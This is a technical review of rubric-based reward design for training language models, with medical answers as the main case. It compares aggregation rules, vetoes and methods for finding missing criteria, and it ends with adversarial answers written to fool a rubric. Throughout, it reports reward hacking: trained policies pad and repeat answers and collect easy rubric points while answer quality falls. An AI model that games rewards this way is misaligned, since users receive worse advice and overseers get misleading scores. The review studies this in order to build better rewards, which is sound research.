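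Some evaluations now correct for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure introduced for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark:

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the original score between 0 and 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters, and c is 0.0000294, or about 1.5 points out of 100 for every 500 characters. *MeditronFO* (2026) applied the same rate to HealthBench. One of its medical models had scored 10.0 points higher than its starting model, but its answers had also grown from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. The length adjustment reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

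At this rate, the 9.6-point gain in Mahmoud and colleagues' run would shrink to 5.6 points. The report on KMed-31B uses a rate 2.7 times as high for HealthBench's hard subset, which would turn the gain into a small loss. Whether the run looks like progress therefore depends on the rate, which is difficult to set. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated a rate by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers. Because these instructions change the answers' content as well as their length, the paper treats the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis. The formula also deducts as much for a necessary warning as for a false statement of the same length.

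### Replications since May 2026

Ryu and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They trained the same model on the same medical and science prompts and used the same rubric-free instructions, with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. Their verifier was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In a test on 40 answers, its verdicts on criteria matched those of frontier models more closely than GPT-OSS-120B's did.

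The trained model won 38.6% of comparisons in science, close to the original 37.6%. In medicine it won 3.1%, whereas in the original experiment GPT-5.4 preferred the untrained model on 73.0% of prompts. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose by 15.0 percentage points and satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell by 3.2, much as before. But the medical answers grew to 9,195 characters, 3.8 times their original length. In one example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help. The trained model recommends the same three antihistamines four times. After answering, it signs off with "Stay well!" and its name, then starts again under a new heading.

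*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used another policy, Qwen3-4B, with three training runs in each of four domains. Two judges compared answers without using the rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers, excluding ties and pairs where the order of the answers changed the verdict.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
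| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges found a loss in medicine and no loss in dialogue or writing, but they disagreed almost completely about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 science pairs. Yet when it checked those preferred answers for repetition and unhelpful material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently detected the padding but gave more weight to completeness.

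*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found no reversal. It trained a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, and two rubric-free judges rated every rubric-trained version above its retrieval-only counterpart. The gains were only about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, and one of the judges was a 7-billion-parameter model. Still, these results and those for writing and dialogue show that rubric training does not always make answers worse when judged without a rubric.

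### How far the judges' instructions decide the result

"Rubric-free" only means that the judges do not see the criteria for the particular prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues still gave them detailed instructions, which amount to a short general rubric. Under these instructions, good conciseness means that "every sentence earns its place", factual correctness deserves special attention, and a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a rubric that mostly rewards content with instructions that put much more emphasis on errors and padding, so some disagreement was to be expected.

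Such instructions can greatly change a policy's win rate. Ryu and colleagues judged several of their policies with a second published prompt. One policy won 20.7% of medical comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under the second prompt, and another went from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both wrote answers about 2.8 times as long as the untrained model's, the same growth as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. These two policies had trained with extra criteria against errors and padding, so their answers were probably better than those from the standard reward. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the policy trained on the standard reward did under the second prompt, so we don't know whether it would have lost there too.

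This weakens the 78.4% figure as a measure of what users would prefer. It doesn't cast doubt on the growth in length, which can be measured without a judge, and the rise in false claims comes from a separate count. The loss in medicine also appears on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were not written for this debate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored its models on these criteria using three judges from different model families. All three rated the trained model lower, though their absolute scores differed widely. One criterion requires that a referral not be buried in long text. The trained model failed it when a user wrote only "My baby has a fever" and it replied with about 10,900 characters.

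The medical results of Mahmoud and colleagues differ from those of Ryu and colleagues, which suggests that a single training run gives only a rough estimate of the size of the loss. The evidence that there is a loss in medicine is stronger, because the loss recurred with other verifiers, another policy and repeated runs.

There is less evidence that missing penalties explain the problem. All the training weights were positive, so no run included a penalty criterion. Turning the criteria that reward the absence of an error into penalties would have changed little, because with an accurate verifier both forms give GRPO the same reward differences between answers. Penalties that grow with the number of errors remain untested, as do penalties too large for a few extra facts to offset.

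In the nearest experiment, Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of absence-based criteria so that a violation would lower the score by at least as much as added content could raise it. The win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test prompts but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench, and the answers stayed almost as long as before. Ryu and colleagues do not report how high the new weights were, and the model chose them separately for each answer, so the same criterion could have different weights for answers in the same group. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria does not seem to be enough on its own, as the 88% calculation above would suggest.

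Measuring the missing qualities directly worked much better. When Ryu and colleagues had the verifier check each sentence for accuracy and necessity and added the result to the reward, the win rate in medicine rose to 68.0%, with only slightly lower coverage of the rubric. This supports the view that the standard reward leaves out something important, although the judge's instructions emphasise the same qualities that the new reward measured. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes most of the problem to adding up separate criteria. None of these experiments had physicians or patients choose between the answers from before and after training.

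## How penalties enter the score

The aggregation rule determines how much a detected fault lowers the score and whether points from other criteria can offset it. To compare the common rules, suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10 points in total and one penalty criterion worth 5. Answer A earns 8 of the positive points but commits the fault, while answer B earns 4 and avoids it.

### Two formulas, one set of advantages

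HealthBench subtracts penalties from the points earned, then divides by the positive points alone:

score = (positive points earned − penalties triggered) / positive points available

A gets (8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3 and B gets 4 / 10 = 0.4. Mahmoud and colleagues define a flipped version, which awards the points of every penalty that the answer avoids and divides by all the points in the rubric:

flipped score = (positive points earned + penalties avoided) / (positive points + penalty points)

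Now A gets 8 / 15 = 0.53 and B gets (4 + 5) / 15 = 0.6. The numbers look more generous, but the flipped score is only a linear rescaling of the HealthBench score. With P positive points and N penalty points in the rubric:

flipped score = (P × score + N) / (P + N)

In the example, this score is two thirds of the HealthBench score plus one third. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added third, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the factor of two thirds, so each answer's advantage is the same under both scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on the same property when it scores all the answers in a group on the same random part of the rubric.

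The formulas can rank answers differently once training adds another term to the reward. Suppose B loses 0.08 for being too long. Under HealthBench scoring B still leads 0.32 to 0.30, but under flipped scoring it trails 0.52 to 0.53. The flipped formula compresses the differences between answers, so the same length deduction has a larger effect. It also gives an empty answer 0.33 instead of 0, which makes average scores hard to compare between rubrics with different shares of penalties.

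Dividing positive points and penalty points by separate totals changes their relative weight. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates one ratio for positive points and another for penalties. If a reward subtracted the second ratio from the first, A would get 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and B would get 0.4. Each penalty point would count as much as two positive points, because this rubric has half as many penalty points as positive points. In a rubric with 50 penalty points, the same 5-point fault would lower the reward by only 0.1.

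### Clipping at zero

The HealthBench score is negative when penalties outweigh the points earned. The benchmark pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) sets negative scores to 0, as does the standard training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The table adds two weaker answers to the example and shows how setting negative scores to 0 affects the advantages.

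| Answer | Positive points | Commits the fault | Score | Advantage | Clipped score | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | yes | 0.3 | +0.82 | 0.3 | +0.70 |
| B | 4 | no | 0.4 | +1.09 | 0.4 | +1.26 |
| C | 3 | yes | −0.2 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.98 |
| D | 0 | yes | −0.5 | −1.36 | 0 | −0.98 |

Clipping gives C and D the same reward, although C contains something useful and D does not. Once an answer's score is below zero, further faults do not lower its reward. If every answer in a group scores below zero, the rewards are all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

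In one case that Ravichandran and colleagues work through, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for never telling the clinician to call for emergency help, a net score of −3 out of 25. Clipping raises this to 0, the same score as an answer that also fails to mention fluids. Flipped scores can't fall below zero, so they need no clipping and the two answers get different scores.

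### Buying back a penalty

The table also shows that GRPO reinforces A despite its fault, because A's other points put it above the group's average. A can even overtake B without correcting the fault. If it adds two easy items worth a point each, such as a reminder to rest and a suggestion to see a doctor, it scores (10 − 5) / 10 = 0.5 against B's 0.4. The flipped scores are 0.67 and 0.6. Any weighted sum allows this kind of compensation as long as the easy points outweigh the penalty.

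A larger penalty can prevent it. If the penalty here were more than 10 points, no answer with the fault could score above zero, whatever else it contained. If negative scores are clipped to zero, though, such an answer would still tie with an empty one.

The haemophilia rubric comes close to this by counting the same omission twice. An answer earns 10 points if it tells the clinician at the start to call for help, and loses 10 if it never does. An answer that does everything else but omits this advice scores (15 − 10) / 25 = 0.2, while one that only says to call for help scores 0.4.

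### Vetoes

Under a veto, an answer cannot make up for a violation by earning points on other criteria, whatever the weights. *CARE* (2026) uses the simplest version, which multiplies the rubric score by 0 if the answer violates any anti-hacking criterion and by 1 otherwise. Under this rule, A gets 0 with or without the two extra items, and B keeps its 0.4.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to questions about images, where one invented object or misread chart value can undermine an otherwise plausible response. Gemini 3 Pro wrote roughly 353,000 criteria for the 50,248 training examples. Half of the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and half on the rubric. If the verifier confirms that a response fell into a pitfall, such as a common hallucination, the response earns nothing, even if its final answer is correct.

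Two details limit the damage from mistakes. The verifier does not receive the image, so each criterion has to include the visual fact it depends on. A call to the verifier that fails for technical reasons does not count as a violation.

Tian and colleagues' model averaged 66.25 on a group of general and academic benchmarks when trained with rewards for the final answer alone. Adding the rubric raised the average to 67.74, and assigning credit to separate parts of the answer raised it to 68.04. They did not train a version without the veto, so these gains do not show what the veto contributed.

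Multiplying by zero has an unwanted effect when scores can be negative, because it raises a score of −0.3 to 0. An answer with a poor score would then gain from violating the veto. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided rule for a reward z, where v is 1 if a check detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise:

reward after veto = z − v × max(z, 0)

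A detected exploit sets a positive reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. Avoiding the exploit adds nothing to the reward, which is meant to keep the model from optimizing for the check itself. But if training compares rewards within a group, an image without the exploit still gains a relative advantage whenever others in the group lose their positive rewards.

A veto can also apply to only part of the score. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, divides its rubric into dimensions. Violating a strict criterion gives its whole dimension a penalty score but doesn't change the scores for the other dimensions.

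### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extends the idea from faults to omissions. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five dimensions, which in medicine follow the phases of a consultation. An answer earns a dimension's weight only if it meets every criterion in that dimension. A penalty criterion is met when the fault is absent.

This changes what each criterion is worth. Suppose a dimension has weight w out of a total weight W, and the policy meets its three criteria independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The chance of completing the dimension is the product of the three, so its expected contribution to the reward is:

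(w / W) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If p₁ rises by a small amount d, the contribution rises by (w / W) × d × p₂ × p₃. The gain from meeting the first criterion more often is therefore proportional to the chance that the answer also meets the other two. In a weighted sum, the gain would be that criterion's own share of the weight times d, regardless of whether the answer met the other two.

Suppose each criterion is worth 4 points, and the policy makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time, names the likely cause 50% of the time and adds a standard reminder 90% of the time. The table shows the expected gain, in points, from meeting one of these criteria 10 percentage points more often.

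| Criterion | Met now | Gain under a weighted sum | Gain when all three must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right emergency decision | 20% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Likely cause | 50% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Standard reminder | 90% | 0.40 | 0.12 |

When criteria are grouped, the one the policy meets least often offers the largest gain. This ordering assumes that the criteria are independent, which real criteria are not, but it still shows why grouping discourages a policy from collecting easy points.

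Grouping has no effect on faults that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric ends each dimension with a failure clause, a sentence naming a condition that fails the dimension regardless of what else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. A language model condensed the prompt's 32 criteria into four dimensions: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), the expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency dimension fails if, among other things, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

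However, the total reward is still the sum of the rewards for each dimension. An answer to this prompt that fails to recognise the emergency loses 59 of 233 points but can still earn the rest, about 75% of the total.

The conjunction also depends on the verifier. In ProRubric, the verifier reads a paragraph describing the dimension and returns a single yes or no, rather than separate verdicts that are then multiplied. This makes every criterion compound, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common kind of false credit comes from accepting a compound criterion that is only partly satisfied.

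### Credit that depends on another criterion

A group treats all its members alike, but some criteria matter only if a particular other one holds. Explaining why the bicarbonate patient should get a partial dose is worth little in an answer that recommends the full dose. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph, which a language model builds once for each rubric. An arrow runs from a condition, called the parent, to the criterion that depends on it. If the verifier gives the dependent criterion a probability p and the parent has a probability q, the method, called GEAR, replaces p with:

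p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to the explanation and 0.1 to the safe dose, making the safe dose a strong prerequisite reduces the credit for the explanation to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

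The rule also covers penalties. For example, a penalty for omitting a statement of uncertainty should apply only if the answer gives clinical advice, so GEAR removes the deduction if the verifier finds no advice.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with three runs for each rule and tested them on medical, legal and writing tasks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
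| No credit unless the parent holds | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than ignoring the relations, probably because one mistaken verdict on a parent removes valid credit from everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, the strict rule kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

About half of GEAR's advantage is available without a graph. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the text of the criteria and added up the verdicts as usual, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Their main scores come from rubrics and so cannot measure harm the rubrics overlook. They also acknowledge that GEAR cannot recover a criterion the rubric omits.

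### ProRubric in medical training

In the fullest test of aggregation so far, the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on the same prompts with different aggregation rules. It reports two HealthBench scores. Coverage uses each conversation's own criteria, and appropriateness uses the 34 physician-consensus criteria, which cover 3,671 of the conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026).

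Physicians wrote these criteria, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers. On cases that physicians had labelled, the model agreed with them slightly less than the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the average of three training runs and, for appropriateness, the standard deviation between runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
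|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in the same groups | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score for the whole checklist | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
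| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted criteria | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. The gain varied between runs (15.5, 7.7 and 9.4 points), but the worst ProRubric run was well above the best weighted-sum run. ProRubric also scored higher with the larger Qwen3-8B, at 45.8 compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

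When the researchers repeated both settings and tested the policy every 50 steps, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at that test but ended at 35.3.

Partial credit for each dimension and a single holistic score both did about as well as giving credit only when every dimension passes, so the paper does not claim that this all-or-nothing rule is best. The effect of the failure clauses is also uncertain. Removing them lowered appropriateness in all three runs, but by only 2.3 points on average, and the removal missed some of them.

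Reweighting the criteria did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria they considered critical, ignored formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria would then have had about 38% of the positive weight, so a policy could still get most of the reward from the other criteria.

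Some controls added a KL penalty, which limits drift from the original model. At a strength of 0.01, appropriateness was 27.9 with the weighted sum and 48.0 with ProRubric, and ProRubric also had higher coverage (30.5 against 27.7). At 0.04, appropriateness rose to 49.3 with the weighted sum and 53.6 with ProRubric, but both policies had coverage of only 28.4 and had barely moved from the untrained model. With the 0.01 penalty, ProRubric thus kept nearly half of the gain in coverage and lost little appropriateness.

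Other judges found differences in the same direction but of different sizes. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training verifier, scored the weighted sum at 69.8, ProRubric at 75.9 and the untrained model at 78.0. GPT-5.6-luna scored them at 14.4, 20.3 and 33.7, and scored the original criteria in groups at 22.4, higher than ProRubric. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of decided comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

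### Edits that show what the reward pays for

The table extends the earlier edit test on 300 clinical cases to the other rewards. It shows how much each edit changed each reward, in points out of 100. Paraphrasing raised the first three rewards by about one point, so changes of that size are probably noise.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric | One holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
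| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |

Grouping the original criteria, without changing their wording, was enough to remove the reward for naming an item. This is the clearest sign that adding up the scores creates a bad incentive.

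Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under every rule, including conjunction. The derivation above suggests why. If a dimension already fails because of one criterion, failing another criterion in it cannot lower the score further. So conjunction strongly penalizes missing an important requirement only when the answer is otherwise nearly complete.

The needless test did not lower the reward under the weighted sum because no criterion forbade it. Grouping changed this only slightly. ProRubric, whose failure clauses can describe such a fault, and the holistic score both clearly lowered the reward.

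### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to failures that the rubric leaves out, but they describe their analysis as correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says that aggregation largely determines whether optimising the rubric helps. Its best evidence is the run that grouped the original criteria without adding requirements, which recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss.

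The other variants are weaker evidence of aggregation's effect because they also change what the verifier considers. ProRubric rewrites the criteria and adds failure clauses. The holistic score uses the original checklist, but in the edit test it fell when an answer recommended a test that no criterion forbade. The verifier evidently applied standards outside the checklist, so holistic scoring added missing criteria as well as changing the aggregation.

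The paper also reports fine-tuning the model, without reinforcement learning, on example answers from the same collection of rubrics and prompts. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score. The result shows that the prompts and example answers are not harmful in themselves. It does not show that the criteria are complete, because fine-tuning trains the model to copy good answers, which does not expose gaps in a rubric.

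An experiment in the paper's appendix allows a more direct comparison. In it, three of the rewards gain the general criterion about directness, scope and fit to the user.

| Aggregation | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding one criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria. Combining the new criterion with a different aggregation gained more than either change alone, as expected if both explanations are partly right. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so a typical addition may gain less. The best of these variants still scored 10 points below the untrained model.

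The balance differs by domain. The table shows how scores on general criteria, such as addressing the request first and avoiding redundant material, changed from the untrained model on 200 prompts in each of four domains.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in the one run that tested it, which supports aggregation. In science, grouping recovered little. Methods that kept the original criteria, whether separate or combined, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten dimensions recovered 7.5 points. The science rubrics also had fewer criteria per question (7.5 instead of about 30) and included negative weights, so it is unclear whether the subject or the form of the rubric explains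 the different results.

Writing improved even under the weighted sum. In the edit test, adding unrequested material to a text raised its weighted-sum reward by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine. A weighted sum can therefore reward extra content without making answers worse. The paper suggests that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but leaves the question open.

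In medicine, the evidence suggests that the damage comes partly from adding up criterion scores and partly from missing criteria. Addition lets a policy replace a hard decision with easy content, and changing only the aggregation repairs about a third of the damage. No aggregation rule can penalize a fault that no criterion checks, such as the invented guideline in the bicarbonate example, so the missing criteria have to be supplied separately.

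ProRubric does worse than the weighted sum when the goal is broad coverage. On ResearchQA, the benchmark of research questions, it scored 61.1 against 62.9 because it summarised the main approaches and sometimes omitted unusual ones. Its average over all seven benchmarks in the paper was higher, at 46.9 against 45.6.

### The price of a veto

Strict rules often give every answer in a group the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. When ProRubric put the whole checklist into a single dimension, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards. *PAPO* (2026) found the same problem with rewards that only mark a final answer right or wrong. The share of answers in groups with identical rewards rose from about 40% to 69% during training, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same time.

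A veto on a common fault can block learning from the start. If 80% of the policy's answers contain the fault, all eight answers in a group will contain it 17% of the time, and at 95% this rises to 66%. Every answer in such a group gets 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group, even about the other criteria. A penalty would also cancel out in such a group, but it would preserve the score differences from other criteria.

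Vetoes can also reject sound answers by mistake. Suppose a rubric has ten vetoes, and each wrongly fires on 3% of sound answers, independently of the others. The chance that none fires on a sound answer is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so about 26% of sound answers lose their credit. If 5 answers in 100 have a real fault, the vetoes would catch at most those 5 and wrongly reject about 25 others.

The error rate may be higher than 3%. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the false-credit rate on positive medical criteria was 4.8% for the strong verifier and 10.3% for the weak one. If penalties were wrongly applied at the same rates, ten vetoes would reject 39% of sound answers with the strong verifier and 66% with the weak one. These shares would be smaller if the errors tended to fall on the same answers.

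Requiring a second check to confirm each veto would reduce false alarms. If the two checks err independently, the false alarm rate falls from 3% to 0.09%, and ten vetoes together reject only about 1% of sound answers. But if each check detects 90% of real faults, requiring both lowers detection to 81%. Two calls to the same model are also unlikely to err independently.

Results with softer rules suggest that a veto need not be the default. Scoring dimensions on four levels did about as well as scoring them all-or-nothing, and GEAR did better than strict gating. A veto makes most sense for a rare, severe fault that the verifier can detect reliably, such as a dose above a stated maximum. An ordinary penalty is safer for faults that are common or hard to judge.

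## Finding failure modes before training

Before training, nobody has seen what the policy will do to raise its score, so the rubric's author has to predict its faults. The easiest way is to ask a language model for likely mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues obtained their pitfall criteria this way, then tested whether they made any difference.

### Rubrics with and without pitfalls

o3-mini used reference answers to write rubrics for about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on different parts of these rubrics and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

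| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |

Using more than the essential criteria raised the score by 2.3 points, but including pitfalls did not change it. The identical scores with and without pitfalls are less precise than they look. In another comparison, the paper reports 35.9% for rubrics from the same model with reference answers, so a difference of about a point may come from chance or differences in other settings.

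Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the generated pitfalls missed the mistakes the policy actually makes. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a pitfall criterion has no effect in groups where no answer makes the predicted mistake. If the policy makes that mistake in 2% of its answers, only 28% of groups of 16 contain it. At 0.2%, the share falls to 3%.

The wording of the pitfalls may also have made them redundant. One example in the instructions for medical rubrics is "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer". An essential criterion already rewards naming (B), so a response that omits it is marked down twice.

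The rubrics also contained few pitfalls, about one each in the larger medical training set. Low weight is a weaker explanation, because the training formula weighted a pitfall nearly as heavily as an essential criterion, and the paper does not specify whether the test used that formula or a single overall score.

Finally, the test may have missed a benefit. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench rewards content, so a policy that made fewer false statements could score about the same. Counting how often the untrained policy makes each predicted mistake would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not report this count.

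### Differences between strong answers

Another way to find missing criteria is to compare two answers that the rubric scores equally and ask what distinguishes them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing the highest-scoring answers, because mistakes in ranking those do the most damage.

They rank the original policy's answers to a prompt by true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rubric's score u uses the same scale but may put the answers in a different order. Under an idealised form of training with a drift penalty of strength β, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to e^(u/β). If q(u) is the true quality of the answers that the rubric scores at u, the average quality after training is:

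average quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

With β at 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the tenth that the rubric scores highest, and fewer than one in 10,000 come from the lowest tenth. Average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.90 with a perfect rubric. It still reaches 0.90 if the rubric reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, but only 0.60 if the rubric reverses the better half.

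GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, and the rubric is used to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to distinguish between them. The fullest version of the method repeats this for four pairs drawn from the answers of 16 models.

In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnose a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. Only one says the patient needs urgent imaging. After GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for imaging and makes a few other changes, the scores are 25 and 22 out of 27.

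Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The trained model's win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics, 26.5% with rubrics refined through one comparison of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 34.4% after the fullest refinement. With one comparison of answers from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was only 22.4%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics soon got worse, and the refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

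GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the gain might be smaller with another judge. Even the refined rubrics often failed to separate strong answers. In pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the answer GPT-4.1 preferred scored higher under the fullest version of the rubrics in 47.9% of cases, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong.

The method produces few negative criteria. Its instructions require that a "yes" on any criterion always be good, which allows avoidance criteria but rules out penalties. On medical prompts, 6.6% of the changes introduced a penalty or prohibition. These came somewhat more often from comparing the weaker model's answers, as expected, since strong answers contain fewer obvious mistakes. The revised rubric for the blood clot has one avoidance criterion, "Avoids incorrect primary diagnosis". Both answers meet it, and it mostly repeats the criterion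 for the correct diagnosis.

This method can miss bad answers that the rubric would score highest, because a pool of answers from the best available models is unlikely to contain them. Such answers do more harm than excellent answers ranked in the wrong order, since the formula depends on the true quality of the answers with the top scores.

### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive decomposition, a method for refining criteria that are too easy to meet. A model writes an initial rubric after seeing eight sample answers. Whenever more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. One filter removes proposals that overlap with existing criteria or contradict them, and another removes those that favour a weak model's answer over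 a strong model's. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, this expanded the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 73.3% of pairs with the new rubrics and 55.6% without a rubric. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, its accuracy was 42.9%, so a poor rubric can make judgments less accurate than using no rubric.

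The printed examples suggest that splitting removes negative criteria. In five of the six examples, the initial rubrics have 33 criteria in total, and seven begin with "Avoids" or "Does not". None of the 130 criteria in the final rubrics begins that way. The sixth example, a simple question about counting apples, keeps both of its negative criteria. In some cases the final rubric comes close to rewarding what the initial one discouraged, as these shortened versions show.

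| Prompt | Initial criterion | Criterion in the final rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Write the shortest possible email selling a service that speeds up websites | Avoids technical jargon and implementation details | Describes technologies such as caching and image optimization |
| How did Greek thought influence science? | Avoids crediting the Greeks with modern concepts such as peer review | Identifies how Greek dialectic shaped peer review |

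The email's initial rubric also set a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria, including statistics, a case study and a metaphor. Brevity is still one of them, but under equal weights it counts for a thirtieth of the score.

The splitting rule probably explains the loss. Nearly all answers from strong models avoid a serious fault, so the method treats a criterion against that fault as too coarse. The same criterion could still help train a weaker policy that commits the fault. The filter based on a weak model may remove other such criteria. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or honesty about uncertainty, and they recommend turning it off there.

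Their weighting rule would help a negative criterion that survived. It gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts rise and fall together, so 20 similar criteria do not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. For uncorrelated criteria, the weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the verdicts, so a criterion that 98% of answers meet would weigh 3.6 times as much as one that half of them meet.

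### Attacking the rubric

Comparing good answers mostly shows what else an answer could include. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write a bad answer that the rubric scores as perfect. Their method, RubricArmor, uses only positive criteria with equal weights, so the reward is the share of criteria an answer meets.

A model first writes a rubric from the prompt. An attacker then reads the prompt and the rubric, writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect. In the paper's example, the answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. A verifier grades the answer on each criterion separately. If the answer passes them all, a judge that sees neither the rubric nor the verdicts decides whether the defect is present and whether it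 seriously harms the answer.

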